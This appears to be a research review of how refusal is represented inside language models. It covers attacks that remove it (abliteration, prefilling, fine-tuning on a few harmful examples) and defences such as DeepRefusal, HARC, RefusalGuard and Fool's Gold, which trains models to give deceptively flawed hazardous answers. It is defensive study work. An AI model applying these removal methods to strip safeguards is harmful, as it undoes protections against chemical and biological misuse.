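Yu and colleagues interpret their refusal feature as a predictor of harmfulness. This is plausible because they measured it at the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors cluster by harmfulness. Joad and colleagues' results on Gemma also support this reading. They computed a direction by comparing harmless requests that the model wrongly refused with harmless requests that it answered. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction. If the usual direction represented refusal in general, the two should have been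 much more similar, although the direction for mistaken refusals was also less stable.

The ReFAT paper's data can't settle whether the feature mostly tracks harm, though. If it does, "refusal feature" is a misleading name, and ReFAT trains a model to refuse when its usual sign of harm is missing. That training would prepare the model less directly for an attack like DAN, which leaves the sign in place.

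### Differences between models

The refusal feature's average value on harmless requests varies between models. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues show that it is near zero in Gemma-2B but not in Llama-3-8B. Removing the feature is therefore almost equivalent to resetting it to that average in Gemma-2B, but not in Llama, so the same procedure can disrupt one model much more than another.

Models also differ in how much of the refusal signal lies along one direction. Lee and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning and copied in the original model's internal vectors at one layer, which restored most refusals. They then copied only the direction that best captured the difference between the two versions. In OLMo-2-13B, this kept 89% of the effect at one layer and all of it at a deeper one. In Llama-3.1-8B it kept between 0% and 39%, and in Yi-1.5-9B about a fifth.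 These results come from only four fine-tuned models.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why refusal becomes so concentrated, based on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Safety datasets contain many refusals that begin the same way, often with "I" or "I'm sorry". When a model trains on the first token of a refusal, the gradient at its last layer is

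$$g = Wp - w_r,$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector for that first token and $Wp$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. Training moves the internal vector in the direction $-g$, which is towards $w_r$. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes towards the same vector.

Labunets measures the variety of openings with a quantity called stable rank, which roughly counts how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. For the first tokens of the refusals it has a simple form:

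$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of refusals with the most common first token}}.$$

This measure is 1 if all refusals open identically and 16 if they divide evenly among 16 openings. The model's internal refusal vectors had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, even across 60 prompts.

To test whether variety helps, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. He compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusal vectors spread over more directions, and removing a single direction stopped fewer refusals. If this holds more widely, the single direction is partly a by-product of formulaic training data, and developers could change it. The experiment covers one small model and doesn't test attacks that remove several directions at once. Labunets doubts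 that varied wording would be a complete defence.

Even models trained on the same data can fail in different places. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three separate pretraining runs for each dataset. They ran the safety training twice on every base model, which made 150 models, and tested them all on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then correlated how often each prompt succeeded in one model with how often it succeeded in another:

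| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Random factors in pretraining, such as the starting weights and data order, therefore affected which jailbreaks worked far more than the choice of dataset did. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was still the best after a new pretraining run in only 27% of comparisons. However, the prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another run on the same data. Chang and colleagues measured behaviour, not internal directions, but their results are a reason to be careful about generalising from any single model's refusal geometry.

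Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion, but they tested whether one direction was enough and did not search for others. Size may well matter, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported cones with more dimensions.

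## Does the hardening hold, even when the weights are public?

Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed can make it keep refusing when an attacker removes that direction, though this doesn't work in every model. Publishing the weights also lets anyone retrain the model, which is harder to defend against. Neither ReFAT nor its closest successor has been tested against retraining, and other refusal-based defences have mostly failed such tests.

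### One fixed direction

The successor is DeepRefusal, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* introduced in 2025. Where ReFAT keeps recomputing a direction for each layer, DeepRefusal uses one direction for the whole network, chosen before training begins, and removes it at random layers and tokens:

$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

Here $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At the chosen value of $p = 0.5$, training removes the direction from a given token at a given layer about a quarter of the time. Some training examples also include the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop partway through and refuse. This counters prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

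The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B with three variants of the method, each changing one part. The table gives attack success rates in percent and MT-Bench scores out of ten.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Refusal direction removed | Prefilling | GCG | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5 | 86.8 | 24.0 | 6.89 |
| Refusal training only | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62.0 | 6.27 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.94 |
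| No harmful openings | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 5.62 |
| A separate direction for each layer | 77.4 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 6.07 |
| Directions recomputed during training | 75.8 | 76.2 | 14.0 | 5.09 |

When trained without the harmful openings, the model still resisted removal of the direction but was vulnerable to prefilling, so the two parts of the training protect against different attacks.

The last variant recomputes its directions, as ReFAT does, and removal still succeeded against it 75.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT itself on Llama-3-8B, but the figures aren't comparable because the variant is DeepRefusal with one part replaced, not a rerun of ReFAT. The tests also differed, with removal succeeding against the original Llama 53.3% of the time in Yu and colleagues' test and 92.5% in this one. The variant may also have trained badly, since it has the lowest MT-Bench score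 and failed against prefilling too. The DeepRefusal researchers say that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal.

DeepRefusal's success also varies between models. The success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction fell from 78.9% to 0.0% on Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. The researchers give no figure for this attack on Mistral-7B, where CodeAttack still worked 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%. These weaker results are not apparent from their headline claim of a reduction of about 95%.

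The outcome is also very sensitive to $p$. On Llama-3-8B, removal succeeded 73.5% of the time at $p = 0.3$ and 3.3% at $p = 0.5$, though the main results give 0.2% for what appears to be the same setting. A developer who picked a slightly too low value could end up with little protection.

In Llama-3-8B, the protection extends beyond the direction used in training. The researchers tried removing directions built in three other ways, including two based on Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, and no attack succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. Each attack removed only one direction, however. They also translated harmful requests into five languages, which matters because ReFAT's visible failures included a reply in Italian. Attack success on Llama-3-8B fell from 20–29% to below 1% in all five.

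The hardening made the model less helpful. Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell by almost a point, though refusal training alone accounts for about two-thirds of that. The hardened model refused 29% of 200 harmless requests chosen to sound risky, compared with 39.5% after refusal training alone and 20% after refusal training with harmful openings. The researchers give no figure for the original model, so it's unclear how much of the hardened model's 29% the training caused.

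### Does the training spread refusal out?

If refusal were spread over many directions, removing one would matter less. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, the researchers expected latent adversarial training (LAT) to spread refusal out in Llama-2-7B, because it disturbs the model's internal vectors during training. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they took the difference between the model's vectors and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. The variation was more concentrated after LAT, with the top two directions accounting for about 74% of it, compared with 54% in the original model.

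Most of that increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from 5% to 20%, while the first direction's share rose from 49% to 54%. So LAT concentrated refusal in the first two directions together more than in the first alone.

With its own refusal direction removed, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. With 520 requests per model, that gap could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that LAT didn't help against this attack. A third model, trained against changes to its input vectors, refused clearly more, at 38.1%. The experiment covers one model and a version of LAT that disturbs a single layer, so it doesn't show how ReFAT or DeepRefusal changes the geometry. The varied refusal openings that Labunets tested spread refusal out, which suggests that training data may matter as much as internal disturbance.

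HARC, the defence that Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, makes no attempt to spread refusal out. It trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together, so that a jailbreak can't suppress one and leave the other without effect. For a harmful request, the main part of the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's internal vectors and the two directions, and $m$ is 0.5. The loss is zero once both similarities reach 0.5. For harmless requests, a matching loss pushes both down to zero or below. Nothing in the formula makes one signal depend on the other, so any link between them has to emerge from training. In the trained layers, the two directions did move closer together.

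Chua and colleagues apply the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer. They had found that a jailbroken model often detects harm while writing a harmful answer, even if it didn't detect harm in the request, but by then it usually keeps answering.

On a harm scale from 0 to 1, HARC cut the average score for answers to four jailbreaks from 0.43 to 0.09 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 on Qwen-2.5-7B. It also reduced Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 10.9% to 3.5%, a much better balance between safety and over-refusal than DeepRefusal's. HARC helped less against CodeAttack, where Llama's score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, because CodeAttack leaves both signals near zero and gives HARC little to amplify.

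Chua and colleagues designed HARC to resist prompts, but they also tried retraining the protected Llama on harmful examples. About 160 examples returned it to its original behaviour, roughly the number needed to undo ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, a defence that redirects a model's internal vectors when it processes harmful content, took about 400 to undo. The researchers say HARC is easy to reverse because it changes only a small part of the model's internal space, which also limits its side effects.

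### When anyone can retrain the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep outsiders from accessing the model's internal vectors. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can edit or retrain the model. They can also measure a new direction in the hardened model instead of using the one its developer trained against. Yu and colleagues did not test ReFAT against retraining, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* explicitly leaves retraining out of scope.

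Abliteration is the popular name for permanently removing a refusal direction from a model's weights. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that altered copies of almost every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release. The paper reviews existing defences and proposes a different one.

The review reports poor results for defences that try to preserve refusal. Like ReFAT, ART (proposed by Kuo and colleagues in 2026) trains a model against simulated abliteration, using the layer where removal does the most damage. In its own evaluation, the escape rate was still 0.49 to 0.68 against variants of the attack. Another method plants a decoy signal so that an attacker removes the wrong direction, but attack success rose back to 0.65 once the attacker allowed for the decoy and measured again.

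Retraining is a broader threat because it doesn't depend on finding a direction. Russinovich cites work showing that fine-tuning adapted to the defence defeats existing tamper-resistance methods in general. He also reports that in TamperBench, a 2026 benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning attacks do the most damage and defences weaken when the attack varies.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned aligned models on only ten harmful examples. Attack success then reached 69% to 75% on Llama-3.1-8B across three benchmarks, and 68% to 74% on Gemma-2-9B. After fine-tuning, harmful requests produced a weaker signal within the original refusal cone, and a newly measured cone had rotated away from the original. So someone with the weights can retrain the model and change the geometry that a defence was built to protect.

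Their remedy, also called RefusalGuard, discourages fine-tuning from moving the model's vectors within the refusal cone's subspace. If $\delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to a vector, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ picks out the part of it in that subspace, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P_{\text{ref}}\,\delta \rVert^2.$$

In the two-number toy model, where refusal lies along the first axis, a change of $(-2, 1)$ would incur a penalty of $4\lambda$ for the first number and none for the second. The penalty kept attack success on Llama between 0.9% and 2% after training on the same ten examples. It also somewhat reduced the model's ability to learn, with accuracy on school mathematics at 67%, compared with 76% after ordinary fine-tuning.

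RefusalGuard works only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it. It is useful to a business adapting a model to its own needs, or to a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but it offers no protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, starts from the assumption that an attacker will succeed in removing refusal. His method, Fool's Gold, trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers once that happens. In simplified form, the first stage of training minimises

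$$
\begin{aligned}
L = &-\log P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{harmful request, direction removed}) \\
&-\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request}) \\
&+ 2\,D(\text{new model}, \text{original model}),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's behaviour on harmless requests has drifted. The structure is close to ReFAT's, except that the model learns to mislead, not refuse, while its refusal direction is missing. A second stage has the model generate answers in the attacked state and trains it to prefer the flawed ones.

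In a small experiment, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When he simulated the attack during training by removing the refusal direction, the average probability of the phrase was 0.5% in the normal model and almost 100% after a real attack. When he trained it in the ordinary way, the probability was 78% in the normal model and 0.1% after the attack. So a model can learn a behaviour that appears only after someone removes its refusal direction, and the removal can also wipe out a behaviour learned in the ordinary way. This supports the basic idea behind ReFAT, though a marker phrase is much simpler than a refusal.

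He then tested the full method on eight models, using hazardous chemical and biological requests that he had kept out of training. A judge model marked an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The table gives the percentage of fatally flawed answers after an attack.

| Model | With Fool's Gold | Without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
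| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8 | 13.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.4 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9 | 18.6 | 71.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6 | 45.2 | 27.4 |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7 | 1.8 | 83.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7 | 6.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1 | 9.8 | 41.2 |

Seven models met the targets he had set in advance, and Qwen3.5-9B did not.

The true gains are probably smaller. An expert in these hazards checked a sample of the verdicts without knowing what the judge had decided. The expert confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws but also found them in 40.4% of the answers that the judge had passed. If those rates hold throughout, a measured flaw rate of $f$ corresponds to a true rate of

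$$0.857f + 0.404(1-f) = 0.404 + 0.453f,$$

so every gain shrinks to 45% of its measured size. For Qwen3-14B, that is about 32 points instead of 71. Even this may be generous. The judge missed 17 of the 22 flawed answers that the expert found from undefended models but only 6 of 39 from defended ones, which would make the undefended models look more accurate than they were.

An attacker can also compare many answers to the same request. When Russinovich combined 64 answers per request, he recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning on accurate outside information also weakened the defence substantially. The method therefore works best against people who can't check the answers against another source, and it does not stop jailbreak prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

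False answers can also be dangerous, because a procedure that fails is not necessarily safe. In one audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Someone who innocently downloads an altered copy could also get confident false answers. On gpt-oss-20b, the problem spread to harmless questions about laboratory protocols, where accuracy after an attack fell by 9.8 percentage points. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says safe deployment would need better control over what the false answers contain.

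### Safety from the training data

Developers can also act earlier, by changing what a model learns in pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of four safety measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, tagging harmful content and adding examples of refusals. The version with all four kept most of its refusals after abliteration. The researchers conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach.

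The evidence for that conclusion is thin. No version had refusal training as its only safety measure, and adding refusals to the filtered and rewritten data made the model more robust. Neither filtering alone nor filtering combined with rewriting preserved refusals. The test used only 50 harmful requests per model.

The attack may also have been weak. As the paper describes it, the researchers took the harmful and harmless vectors and subtracted each set's own average before looking for a direction. That would erase the difference between the averages, which is the refusal feature. Qwen3-14B lost no refusals in their test, but Russinovich did remove refusal from that model. He warns that a simple attack can fail on a model that a better attack breaks, so he checked that each attack had worked before measuring his defence.

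Filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model rather than to make it refuse. If a model never learns how to make a weapon, removing its refusals reveals little of use. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering pretraining data to make open-weight models resist tampering. A test that counts refusals, like Agnihotri and colleagues', can't measure this benefit, because a filtered model might agree to help and still have nothing dangerous to offer. But Russinovich points out that filtering can't protect models that have already been trained, and his fine-tuning results suggest that someone with accurate information from elsewhere could restore some of the missing knowledge.
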